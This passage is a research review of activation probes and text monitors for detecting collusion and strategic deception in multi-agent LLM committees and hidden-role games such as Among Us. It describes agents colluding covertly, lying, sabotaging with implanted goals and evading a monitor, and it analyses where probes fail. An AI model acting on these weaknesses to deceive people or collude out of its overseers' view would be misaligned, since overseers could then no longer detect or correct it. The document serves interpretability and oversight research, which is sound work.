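A run counts as successful collusion if every colluder votes for the target, so a rule that flags any run with a vote for the target catches every success. Its AUROC after the vote was 0.990. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it doesn't flag, so about 2% of the negative runs must have contained such a vote. Before the vote, the rule catches nothing. Mohsin and Rahman call this problem outcome leakage. Two language models that judged the transcripts also benefited from it, with an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

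They write that NARCBench's CORE tier has the same flaw, but this isn't clear because Rose and colleagues describe the measurement in two ways. In one place, they average CORE's activations over the three rounds of discussion before the vote. In another, they measure in the final phase, when the agents give their recommendations. They did select runs by outcome, discarding 14 of their 50 colluding runs because the colluders had not both voted for the target or had shown no sign of coordinating. Their CORE results therefore cover only collusion that the colluders carried out as planned.

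Mohsin and Rahman instead scored all 1,000 attempts at the end of the discussion, including the 588 that failed. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had argued for the target in public. These made up 19% of the successes, which implies that about 14% of them succeeded, compared with about 78% of the rest. The agents sometimes barely tried to collude. In 15.4% of the colluding runs, an automatic check found that they had neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

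If the colluders don't argue for the target, a monitor that reads the discussion has little evidence of collusion. To test such a monitor, the researchers had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while their best probe caught 86%.

They treat the 5% as an upper bound on what any reader of the public record could achieve, but in their own results a classifier that counted words in the same public messages caught 20% of attempts, and one of the language-model judges caught 25%. Wording and tone must reveal something that the agents' positions don't. The result still fits the suspicion that a probe beats text monitors because it has access to the private brief.

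### Agents who received the brief and declined

With Rose and colleagues' recipe, a probe trained on the new committee runs had an AUROC of 0.78 against all the negatives together. Its AUROC was 0.46 against decliners, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.60 against honest coordinators, whose brief asks them to examine the evidence carefully. The probe apparently responds to almost any private brief, largely regardless of what the brief asks for.

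The 0.46 result could also occur if the decliners' note, which refers to the scheme too, raised the score as much as a decision to collude does, so that the two effects cancelled. The result for honest coordinators makes this less likely, because they have no such note and still score almost as high as colluders.

Mohsin and Rahman got a similar result with AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations are far from those of normal agents. Its code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from the description. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary honest agents.

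They also trained a classifier on only message length, the agent's position in the speaking order, the number of messages and the committee size, with no access to the model or the text. Its AUROC was 0.883 for colluders against ordinary honest agents and 0.542 for colluders against decliners. These surface features can predict collusion as a game's name can predict its equilibrium, without involving anyone's intentions. A probe that scores 0.95 on the standard comparison with honest agents may have learned little beyond such features.

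Research on single models has raised the same worry. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that some probes detect a deceptive prompt rather than successful deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the standard training method as explicitly training a probe to predict which prompt the model received.

### Taking the brief away

One remedy is to include decliners in the training data. Mohsin and Rahman trained a "hard-negative" probe, whose negative examples included decliners, honest coordinators and other agents that resemble colluders. This probe, the one that caught 86% of attempts, also separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00.

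But a decliner's prompt contains a note that a colluder's lacks, so the probe could be detecting a brief without a note and ignoring everything the agent does. A test of this deleted the brief and the private messages from the context, kept the agents' public messages, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats of the test, it fell from about 1.00 to 0.746 on a code-review task, 0.797 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.774 with Qwen3-32B. The threshold for a replication, set in advance, was 0.75 or less, so only the code-review result qualifies.

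The drop doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe had mostly been reading the instruction. Deleting the private messages also removes the exchanges in which colluders agreed to the plan and decliners rejected it, so a probe that detected an agent's own commitment would lose its signal too. Without any brief, a model processing a public message also lacks the context that would lead it to represent a collusive goal or a decision about one. The remaining 0.61 can reflect only what the public messages reveal. The test therefore shows that most of the signal came from the private context, but not which part of that context mattered.

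Mohsin and Rahman also acknowledge that messages without their brief are unlike anything in the probe's training data, so the probe may fail for that reason alone. A cleaner test would leave the brief in place and give the colluders a matching note saying that they have decided to take part. Both groups would then have a brief and a note, so a probe that only checked for a missing note would fail.

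The comparison of agents with identical prompts is more convincing. The hard-negative probe flagged 90% of the colluding runs in which the agents acted on the brief. It also flagged 59% of those in which they made no private deal and did not vote for the target, compared with 5% of runs with decliners. Most of the probe's response therefore remains when agents do not act on their instructions. Some of these agents may have intended to collude but never did, in which case the probe would be right about their goal but a poor predictor of their actions.

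### Agents who could choose

The free choosers were given the colluders' brief and told that following it was entirely their own decision. Of these agents, 1,802 joined the scheme (they agreed in private or voted for the target) and 560 refused. The hard-negative probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.86.

On a scale where the average negative message scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, refusers averaged 2.17 and joiners 4.92. The shared prompt can account for the refusers' 2.17 points, but joiners scored 2.75 points higher. This suggests that slightly more than half of the joiners' score comes from the decision, or from what they wrote after making it. Mohsin and Rahman instead take the averages to mean that most of the score follows the prompt.

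They then trained a decision probe to separate joiners from refusers. Because both groups have the same prompt, it can't succeed by detecting the brief. For this they counted as joiners only the 674 agents who had both agreed in private and voted for the target. The AUROCs of the three probes were:

| Comparison | Published recipe | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
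| The same, without the brief and private messages | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.93 is notable because the decision probe's training data contained no decline notes. Mohsin and Rahman emphasize the 0.73 more, and conclude from it that the decision is still in the activations when the instruction is gone. But the earlier objection applies here too. Without the private context, the two groups differ only in their public messages, so the 0.73 shows that a decision to collude can be detected in what an agent says, not that the model represents the decision while it writes. Comparing the probe with a text classifier on the same public messages would show how much the activations add. The 0.73 also depends on a strict definition of joining. When Mohsin and Rahman defined joining by the vote alone, the figure dropped to 0.62, about the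 same as for the hard-negative probe.

The 0.98 also has a simpler explanation. Agents tell their partners in the private channel what they have decided before they speak in public, so the words "I'm in" may already be in the context when the probe is applied. The same problem arises when a model writes down its opponent's likely move before a probe decodes it. The probe's mistakes fit this explanation. Its worst false alarms are on honest coordinators, who also agree to things in private, and Mohsin and Rahman say that it encodes private agreement more than covert intent. Committees with only one briefed agent would be a better test, because a lone agent has no private channel in which to announce its choice.

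The probe's results may also depend on the scenarios. Agents were not randomly assigned to join or refuse, and some motives are probably easier to accept than others. If most agents agree to protect a vendor's reputation but few agree to misallocate a liver, a probe could rank the agents well just by detecting the more acceptable motives. Comparing joiners with refusers in the same scenario would rule this out.

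The decision probe is a weak monitor that misses more than half of collusion attempts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after Mohsin and Rahman expanded its training data to include honest coordinators and other agents that hadn't been told to collude. Training on more joiners didn't help.

### A goal trained into the weights

Deleting a brief removes the goal along with the instruction, so Mohsin and Rahman also tested a goal without any instruction. They took the replies of colluders who had acted on their brief, deleted the brief from the context, and fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those replies. They trained another adapter in the same way on the replies of honest coordinators. Then they ran committees on ten new scenarios in which every agent had the same honest prompt and some used one of the adapters.

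The implanted goal changed how agents voted. In a pilot, agents with the colluders' adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents with the honest adapter or the original weights never did.

Both probes were trained only on agents with a brief, but they also detected the implanted agents, which had none. In distinguishing these from agents with the honest adapter, the hard-negative probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and the decision probe 0.928. Mohsin and Rahman had registered the test and its criterion for success before they trained the adapters. This result is the best evidence that the probes detect more than the presence of a brief.

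The public messages explain part of the result, since a word-based classifier that had trained on these very runs reached 0.807. To exclude what the agents had already revealed, Mohsin and Rahman looked only at messages from before any of the implanted agents had argued for the target. The table shows how the AUROCs changed as they tightened this condition:

| Messages included | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
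|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Before anyone argued for the target in public | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| Before anyone argued for it in public or in private | 0.970 | 0.668 |

The last row uses only 133 messages from implanted agents, and the 95% interval for the decision probe runs from 0.50 to 0.79. So once the agents' own statements are removed, little evidence remains that a probe can detect a decision, although the hard-negative probe still detects some signal.

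The probe may be detecting a goal, but it could also be detecting a trace of the training text. Colluders' replies differ from honest coordinators' in tone as well as purpose, and training on them may push the activations in a particular direction whatever the model's goal. The honest adapter controls for fine-tuning in general, but not for this difference in tone. One could test this by training a colluding adapter whose goal becomes active only after a certain word appears in the prompt, and an honest adapter trained on prompts containing the same word. A permanent trace would raise the probe's score with or without the word, while a goal should raise it only when the word is there.

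The adapter also learned something narrower than the colluders' original goal. Because the brief was removed, the training data contains no reason why the target should win. The model can learn only to join its partners in supporting whichever option the evidence doesn't favour. Mohsin and Rahman say this is closer to sabotage than to collusion with a motive. A probe might detect that an agent is arguing against the evidence.

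Neither probe would have worked well as an alarm in these committees. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on the main benchmark, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with implanted agents, but also 21% of the runs with the honest adapter and 28% of those with the original weights. The decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the runs with implanted agents.

### Erasing the direction and adding it

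To find out whether colluders use what the probe detects, Mohsin and Rahman removed the component of the activations along the probe's direction while the colluders were writing. The success rate fell from 41% to 26% (95% interval: 18% to 35%). When they removed a random direction instead, the rate was 43%.

This is decent evidence that the direction plays a part in collusion. But the rate didn't drop close to the 2% of honest coordinators, as it should have if erasing the direction had removed the goal. The model could have recovered the goal from the brief, which was still in the context, or it may also represent the goal along other directions. The erasure may also have made the agents worse at following any private brief. Erasing the same direction from honest coordinators would be a useful check, because their behaviour should stay the same if the direction concerns collusion.

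Adding the direction to decliners did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. If the direction represented the decision to collude, adding it should have made at least some of them do so. But decliners are hard to steer because the added vector has to counteract explicit text. Their prompt states that they have refused, and most have already told their partners so. Free choosers who have not yet answered would be easier to steer.

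Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents having an active goal, not deciding to pursue it. This fits the results. Adding a goal to decliners should change little because they have ruled out acting on it, while removing it from colluders should make them less effective. Mohsin and Rahman say they have not tested this interpretation.

### What can be said for NARCBench

The current version of the NARCBench paper doesn't discuss this criticism, but Rose and colleagues had considered whether their probes might be detecting features of the prompt. They varied the names, motives and tone of the briefs, and gave all four agents an identical request for a final recommendation. They provisionally assume that any remaining signal reflects how an agent represents its role, but say they can't verify this directly.

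The researchers' safeguards don't rule out that the probe detects the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. The colluders' brief is in the system prompt, at the start of the context, and is still there when the researchers record the activations. Ending every prompt with the same request doesn't remove it. The researchers also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But none of these agents had a brief, so the control probe would have failed whether or not the main probe was detecting briefs.

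The 14 colluding runs that Rose and colleagues discarded would be more informative. The researchers mention that agents told to collude sometimes find the instruction morally objectionable and ignore it. These agents decline on their own, with no note that reveals their decision. Scoring the discarded runs would be an easy test on the original data, although there may be too few for a precise answer.

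A better defence is that detecting a brief can be useful. An overseer who wrote all the prompts doesn't need a probe to find out what they contain. But an attacker may hide an instruction in a document that an agent reads, and Mohsin and Rahman name this as a case where such a probe would be worth having. The overseer would presumably want an alarm even if the agent refused, because the next agent to read the document might not. The probe also does more than match words. A word-based classifier that could read the prompts themselves caught only 49% of attempts at 1% false alarms, compared with the hard-negative probe's 86%, so the probe recognises briefs in wordings it hasn't seen. (It caught fewer colluders when Mohsin and Rahman told them about the monitor and asked them to evade it, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.)

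This defence doesn't cover agents who start to collude without being asked. On existing recordings of such agents, the probe of Mohsin and Rahman had an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect from a probe that detects the instruction. A word-based classifier reached 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found that such agents almost never put their coordination into words, but they generated new runs in the same environment and searched only the agents' justifications and reflections. The open discussion in the existing recordings was in the channel between the agents. The two findings may both be correct, and together they show that how visible such collusion is depends on the runs and on where one looks.

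All these results come from open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. One person wrote the code-review scenarios and all the instructions, and both tasks share the same structure. More capable models may form clearer intentions before they state them, which might make a decision probe work better. Nobody has tested this on committees of frontier models.

### A goal, a decision or an alliance

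The experiments give fairly good evidence that the hard-negative probe responds to a collusive goal. It flags agents that have the brief but don't act on it, doesn't flag most agents that have refused, and flags agents whose goal comes from their weights. None of these results is conclusive on its own, because a brief, a missing note and a trace of the training text could each explain one of them, but a collusive goal could explain all three.

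The evidence that a probe reads the decision is weaker. The decision probe works best after an agent has stated its choice, and it was barely better than guessing on implanted agents who had not yet done so. A model may not decide until it has to write an answer, just as it may not work out a character's belief until somebody asks. In that case, there would be no decision to decode during the discussion.

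There is almost no evidence that the model represents the alliance. Mohsin and Rahman used their probe's scores to identify the colluders, and one of their statistics picked out exactly the right agents before the vote. But these were the agents given the brief, so a list of briefed agents would have been just as accurate.

The probe results also don't establish that the goal is "shared". A solo deceiver has the same hidden goal as the colluders but no partner, so comparing the two would help show whether a probe detects the goal or the alliance. Mohsin and Rahman generated 300 runs with solo deceivers and left them out of the probes' training data. In later layers of the network, the probes flagged almost all of these agents, which suggests that they detect a concealed goal there, whether or not the agent has a partner. If a probe trained on colluders and solo deceivers could tell them apart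 in new scenarios, with private messages of similar length and content in both groups, it would be the first in this line of work to detect something about the partnership itself.

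## Deception probes in hidden-role games

The solo deceivers in the committee experiments had an audience but no partners. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 study for the same idea, that the other person's false belief becomes a sub-goal of the deceiver's plan. A model that deceives in this sense needs some estimate of what a particular listener believes.

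Saying something false doesn't require estimating what the listener will believe. An actor on stage says false things without expecting the audience to believe them. True statements can also deceive. In an example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. If she also saw him leave, she is misleading Bob without lying.

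Behaviour can reliably cause false beliefs without being intended to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues contrast the dog with a poker player who bluffs because of how she expects her opponent to react. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

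### The standard deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the usual probes for deception in single models in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. For the RepE probe, a model is given an instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed in both cases by the same true scientific fact. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received from its activations at the words of the fact. The Roleplay probe is trained on short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

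*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that these probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B in their original tests. In one test scenario, a model playing a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* adds that the probes catch lies with few false alarms but also respond to honest text that discusses deception. This is a serious weakness in hidden-role games, where honest players spend much of their time discussing who is lying.

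The RepE probe's training data contains no lies. Since the model processes the same true sentence under both instructions, the probe can learn only what the instruction changes. This could be an intention to deceive, or just a trace of having read the word "dishonest".

### Impostors on a spaceship

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested such probes on models that had a reason to deceive other players. The game Among Us has hidden roles, like The Chameleon. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks while two impostors, who know each other's roles, secretly kill them. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors.

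The prompt gave each model its role and the rules but no advice on how to deceive. Before each action, the model wrote a summary of events and a plan. After killing a player, one Llama-3.3-70B impostor wrote a plan to call a meeting itself to shift attention elsewhere.

The researchers ran 400 games between Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, and had GPT-4o-mini rate every step for lying and for deception. A lie had to be false, while a true statement could count as deception if it was meant to mislead. They trained linear probes on the activations of Phi-4's middle layer. A probe trained on RepEng, a set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples from outside the game, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.996 for deception.

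The probes trained on dishonesty failed to transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of right and wrong answers with no instruction to be dishonest, so they detect more than false text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is because a model given a wrong answer isn't trying to deceive anyone. When they let Phi-4 continue wrong answers, it often returned to the truth. For example, after "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will", it wrote that they get tired and sore.

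But the 0.996 is hard to interpret because, as the researchers say, the deception label is nearly the same as the impostor role. They also measured how the RepEng probe's AUROC depended on what Phi-4 had in its context:

| Text in the context | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the player's written reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus the state of the game | 0.938 | 0.967 |
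| Plus the system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row aren't surprising, since impostors are told their role in the system prompt. The 0.984 comes from a condition in which Phi-4 only processes a sentence that somebody said in a game, with no role or plan in its context. Phi-4 isn't deceiving anyone there, so the probe must be picking up something in the sentence itself. A classifier given only the text might do as well, but the paper doesn't report one.

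The role may also account for much of the result on lying. Suppose that crewmates never lie, and that impostors take two-sevenths of the steps and lie in half of them. Truthful impostor steps then make up one-sixth of all truthful steps, so a detector based only on the role has an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.92.$$

In practice, impostors may lie less often than that. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites work on Among Us in which impostors relied on equivocation rather than outright lies. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that in WOLF, a test based on the similar game Werewolf, the werewolves said they had made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns.

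One comparison suggests that the RepEng probe detects more than a player's role. A probe trained on records of the game scored 1.000 on deception but only 0.863 on lying, as a role detector would if impostors seldom lie. The RepEng probe scored higher on lying, though slightly lower on deception. Comparing impostors' lies with their own truthful statements would settle whether it detects more than the role.

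The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3.3-70B, a feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception reached 0.851. Another, for contexts that involve lying or questioning someone's truthfulness, scored 0.182, meaning it was stronger in crewmates. This fits the game, because crewmates are looking for liars. Steering with the best features didn't make impostors more honest. Weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering produced confused text.

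Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might detect words associated with the two roles, and that the models were probably trained on text about Among Us. Renaming the game and its roles would be an easy first check for both problems.

### The instruction, the persona and the answer

Work from 2026 suggests that probes of this kind often detect the instruction to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but they gave the right answer in 29% to 41% of cases. The probe separated these correct answers from honest answers about as well as it separated lies from honest answers. The AUROCs for lies and correct answers were 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar notes that the probe may be detecting a failed intention to lie. This is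 possible, but a model that answers correctly hasn't deceived anyone, and it resembles the committee members who received the collusion brief and declined.

The same probe also transferred badly. In the largest model, its AUROC was 0.147 on a dataset in which models contradict their own beliefs, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. This shouldn't happen if the probe detects a general representation of deception.

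To take the prompt out of the comparison, von Klinski and colleagues had models adopt personas such as a flat-earther. They first compared the persona's false answers with true answers given by the ordinary assistant, then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. In a further test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers as more honest in Llama 3.3 70B:

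| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Roleplay | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers trained the new probe on simple facts, including cases where an instruction demanded the wrong answer. Its success shows that the activations contain information about truth that the older probes miss. The failures under personas count less against a probe meant to detect deception, since a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone. The same reasoning doesn't excuse the failure on the brackets, where the RepE probe rated the wrong answer as more honest in 83% of comparisons, apparently because that answer followed the instruction.

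In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact, a scenario with an incentive to hide it, and a question from a user, but no instruction to deceive. A second model sorted the answers into honest and deceptive ones. A probe trained on these answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on new answers of the same kind, and 0.999 on answers from a model that had been told to lie. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.92 on the uninstructed answers.

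A probe trained on the uninstructed cases scored 0.60 just before the model began to answer, barely better than guessing. If some scenarios had provoked more deception than others, a probe could have distinguished them at that point, so the 0.98 comes mostly from the answer itself. But the true fact is also in the context, so the probe could be detecting that the answer contradicts or omits it. Detecting either would not show that the model represents what the user believes.

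Luikham's steering worked better than steering in Among Us. Adding a direction derived from instructed deception raised the average fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions, although, judging by the percentages, he had only about 29 such answers. So a direction can control whether the model deceives, but it could do this by making false answers more likely regardless of who is listening.

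Probes that haven't been trained on uninstructed deception detect it less reliably than instructed deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector separated truthful answers from instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUROC for uninstructed deception was only 0.53 to 0.72.

### Too few examples, and an easier target

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. Current models rarely deceive strategically without a prompt that encourages it, and such prompts often invite role-play. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Its reply begins "I snap to attention" and describes the agent's face, as a short story would. The statement to the President is false, but the model may not represent the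 President as a real person it is deceiving. A model that lies in Among Us may likewise not represent the other players as real.

One alternative is to look for statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with 163,016 labelled transcripts, some of them from games played in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's environment. They explicitly don't try to detect deceptive intent or misleading true statements. In one test, two models deny having a certain hidden goal in identical words, but only one was trained to have it, so only that model is lying. A reader couldn't tell the two apart from the text of the denials, but with the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

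A falsehood probe can also catch some deception that involves no false statement. After each action, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", then use the probe to score that answer. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue hidden side tasks, this gave an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly better than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions (97.7%). An overseer could use the same method on an impostor who misleads with true statements. The probe would then show whether the impostor lies to the overseer, but not what it wanted the crewmates to believe.

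### One lie, two listeners

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the words the same and changed what the speaker believed. A researcher could test for a representation of the listener by keeping both the words and the speaker's belief the same and changing what the listener knows, but none of the studies described here do this.

Suppose Red, an impostor, has killed someone in Electrical. Blue saw it happen, and Yellow was elsewhere. Red now talks to each of them privately and can say "I was in Medbay". The conversations have to be private because a lie told in a meeting could fail with Blue and still work on everyone else.

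*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a trusting listener with Bayes' rule. Let $b$ be the listener's prior probability that Red was in Medbay, and suppose that the listener expects Red to tell the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$. After hearing the claim, the listener believes it with probability

$$b' = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,b}{(1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon\,(1-b)}.$$

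With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same sentence has very different effects:

| Listener | Belief that Red was in Medbay, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, who saw nothing | 50% | 90% |
| Blue, who saw the killing | 0% | 0% |

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, makes the same distinction between lies the listener believes and lies that fail because the listener already believes the opposite. If Red gains as much from being believed as it loses from being caught, lying benefits Red on average only when the chance of being believed is above one half. Red should therefore lie to Yellow but not to Blue.

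The first check is whether the model does this. If it lies equally often to both, its deception resembles the dog's whining, and there is little reason to look for an underlying representation of the listener's belief.

If the model distinguishes between them, the researcher can insert "I was in Medbay" as its reply to each listener and record the activations. A probe for falsehood should score both replies alike, because Red knows both are false. A probe for what the listener believes should score them differently. Since the prompt says who saw what, the researcher should compare this second probe, as usual, with a predictor given only the prompt. The researcher should also vary how Blue finds out, for example through a security camera or another player's report, and include a case where Blue was in the room but the lights were out.

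Impostors can move between rooms through vents, which allows a harder case. Blue sees Red enter Medbay but doesn't know that Red then took the vent to Electrical. Blue already has a false belief about where Red was, so the model has to separate Blue's belief from the truth, as in the story about Noor and the milk.

An interchange intervention would show whether the model uses this information. The researcher finds the part of the activations that seems to hold what the listener knows, and copies it from the conversation with Yellow into the one with Blue. If the model uses the information, Red should now lie to Blue, even though the prompt still says Blue saw everything. If the listener has no vote and no way to tell anyone, the same change should make little difference.

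The copied part might contain only a tendency to lie, not a belief about the listener. To test this, the researcher can copy it into a game where Red is an honest crewmate who witnessed the killing together with Blue. Red normally has no reason to tell Blue what they both saw. After the copy, Red should explain what happened if the copied part represents "this listener doesn't know", but start lying if it represents "lie".

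### What an overseer would gain

A signal about the listener's belief could reveal deception that uses only true statements, like Alice's answer about Jim. It could also help separate deception from fiction. When a user asks for a story, the model shouldn't represent the user as believing it, even if its sentences are false.

In a group, the signal could also say something about alliances. When a colluder misleads a committee, its partner already knows the truth and the honest members don't. If the colluder's activations show which members it takes to be ignorant, an overseer learns who may be in on the plan. A per-agent suspicion score can't provide this. (Knowing the truth isn't the same as being an ally, since Blue knows the truth about Red too.)

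On its own, such a signal would raise far too many false alarms, because a model also has to estimate what a user doesn't know when it explains something. The overseer would have to look for cases where the model predicts that its words will leave the listener with a false belief, which requires combining the signal with evidence of what the model represents as true.

It's also unclear whether or when current models form such estimates. As with the beliefs of story characters, a model may work out what Blue knows only when it needs to, while generating its message. An overseer might then have very little time to act on the signal before the listener hears the lie.

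## Experiments that would test for each kind of strategic representation

The test with two listeners changes one fact that should affect the speaker's choice and keeps everything else the same. The same approach would work for an opponent's incentives, second-order beliefs, equilibria and coalitions. The four designs proposed below use numbers small enough to check by hand, and in each one a player who ignores the variable being tested behaves differently from one who takes it into account.

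### The opponent's incentives

A model and an opponent each choose A or B, once and at the same time. The two versions of the game differ only in the opponent's payoffs (the model's points come first):

| | Version 1: opponent plays A | Version 1: opponent plays B | Version 2: opponent plays A | Version 2: opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4, 3 | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Model plays B | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

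In version 1, A is dominant for the opponent, so the model should expect A and play A itself, which earns 4 points instead of 1. In version 2, B is dominant for the opponent, so the model should play B, which earns 2 points instead of 0.

If the opponent plays A with probability $p$, the model's expected score is $4p$ from A and $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$ from B, so A is better when $p$ is above 0.4. A player who ignores the opponent's payoffs and treats the opponent's two actions as equally likely expects 2 points from A and 1.5 from B, and so plays A in both versions. So does a player who wants the highest total for both sides. A cautious player who compares the worst cases plays B in both versions.

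A model could switch correctly by following one simple rule, choosing whichever letter gives the opponent the higher payoff. The researcher can test for this rule by swapping the labels of the model's own two actions. The best response is then B in version 1 and A in version 2, the opposite of the rule's answers.

A probe would add little in this game. The opponent's dominant action follows from the difference between two numbers in the prompt, so a linear predictor could find it from those numbers alone. An interchange intervention would be more informative. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) used this method to test whether a network works like a given algorithm. Here, the algorithm would find the opponent's dominant action and then choose the best response to it.

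The researcher picks two prompts, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the base and the source. She runs the algorithm on the base but replaces its intermediate result with the one from the source. If $u$ stands for the model's own payoffs, $v$ for the opponent's, and $d(v)$ for the opponent's dominant action, the algorithm's new answer is

$$\text{best response}\big(u_{\text{base}},\, d(v_{\text{source}})\big).$$

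She then does the same to the network by copying the part of the activations that supposedly holds $d(v)$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a network approximates an algorithm.

The choice of prompts matters a lot. If the base is version 1 and the source is version 2, the copy should change the model's answer from A to B. But the answer would also change if the copied part contained only the source's finished answer. A better source is version 2 with the model's own labels swapped:

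| | Opponent's dominant action | Model's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Base: version 1 | A | A |
| Source: version 2 with the model's own labels swapped | B | A |
| Base with the source's opponent | B | B |

Both prompts call for A, so a finished answer would leave the model's choice unchanged. Only information about the opponent should make it play B. (Prakash and colleagues' lookback experiment was convincing for the same reason.)

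The researcher also needs a case where the copy should have no effect. If she raises the model's payoff for playing A when the opponent plays B from 0 to 3, A becomes dominant for the model, and it should keep playing A whatever she copies about the opponent.

Even then, the copied part might encode the opponent's expected action rather than its incentives. To distinguish these, the researcher can use a base prompt that describes an unusual opponent who always picks the action with the lower payoff for itself. In version 1, this opponent plays B, so the model should too. The researcher then copies the part from a version 2 prompt with an ordinary opponent. If the copied part represents B as having the higher payoff for the opponent, the model should switch to A, because the unusual opponent should now choose A. If it represents the opponent as playing B, the model should keep playing B.

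### What the opponent believes about the model

For second-order beliefs, the model keeps the same payoffs (4 and 0 for playing A, 1 and 2 for playing B). The opponent now earns 1 point if both players choose the same letter and nothing otherwise, so it needs to predict the model's choice. The prompt adds that one of the model's payoffs is misprinted in the opponent's copy of the table, and that the opponent hasn't noticed:

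| Misprint | Opponent's belief | Opponent plays | Model's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets 3 instead of 0 for A against B | A is dominant for the model | A | A |
| The model gets 5 instead of 1 for B against A | B is dominant for the model | B | B |

Both beliefs are false, because neither action is dominant for the model. The prompt never states the beliefs, so the model has to work them out from the misprinted table. A player who ignores the misprint sees the same game twice and has no reason to switch.

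A model that mistook the misprinted payoffs for its own would also switch from A to B. An opponent who wants to choose a different letter from the model's would expose this mistake. If the opponent believes that A is dominant for the model, it plays B, and the model should also play B. If it believes that B is dominant, it plays A, and so should the model. The confused model would do the opposite in both cases. As a further control, experimenters can add to the prompt that the opponent has spotted and corrected the misprint. The misprinted numbers stay in the text but should no longer affect the model's choice.

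The interchange intervention uses both kinds of opponent. In the source, the opponent wants to match and believes that B is dominant for the model, so it plays B and the model should play B. In the base, the opponent wants to mismatch and believes that A is dominant for the model, so it also plays B and the model should play B. The researcher copies only the opponent's belief from the source into the base. The base opponent should then expect B and play A, so the model should answer A.

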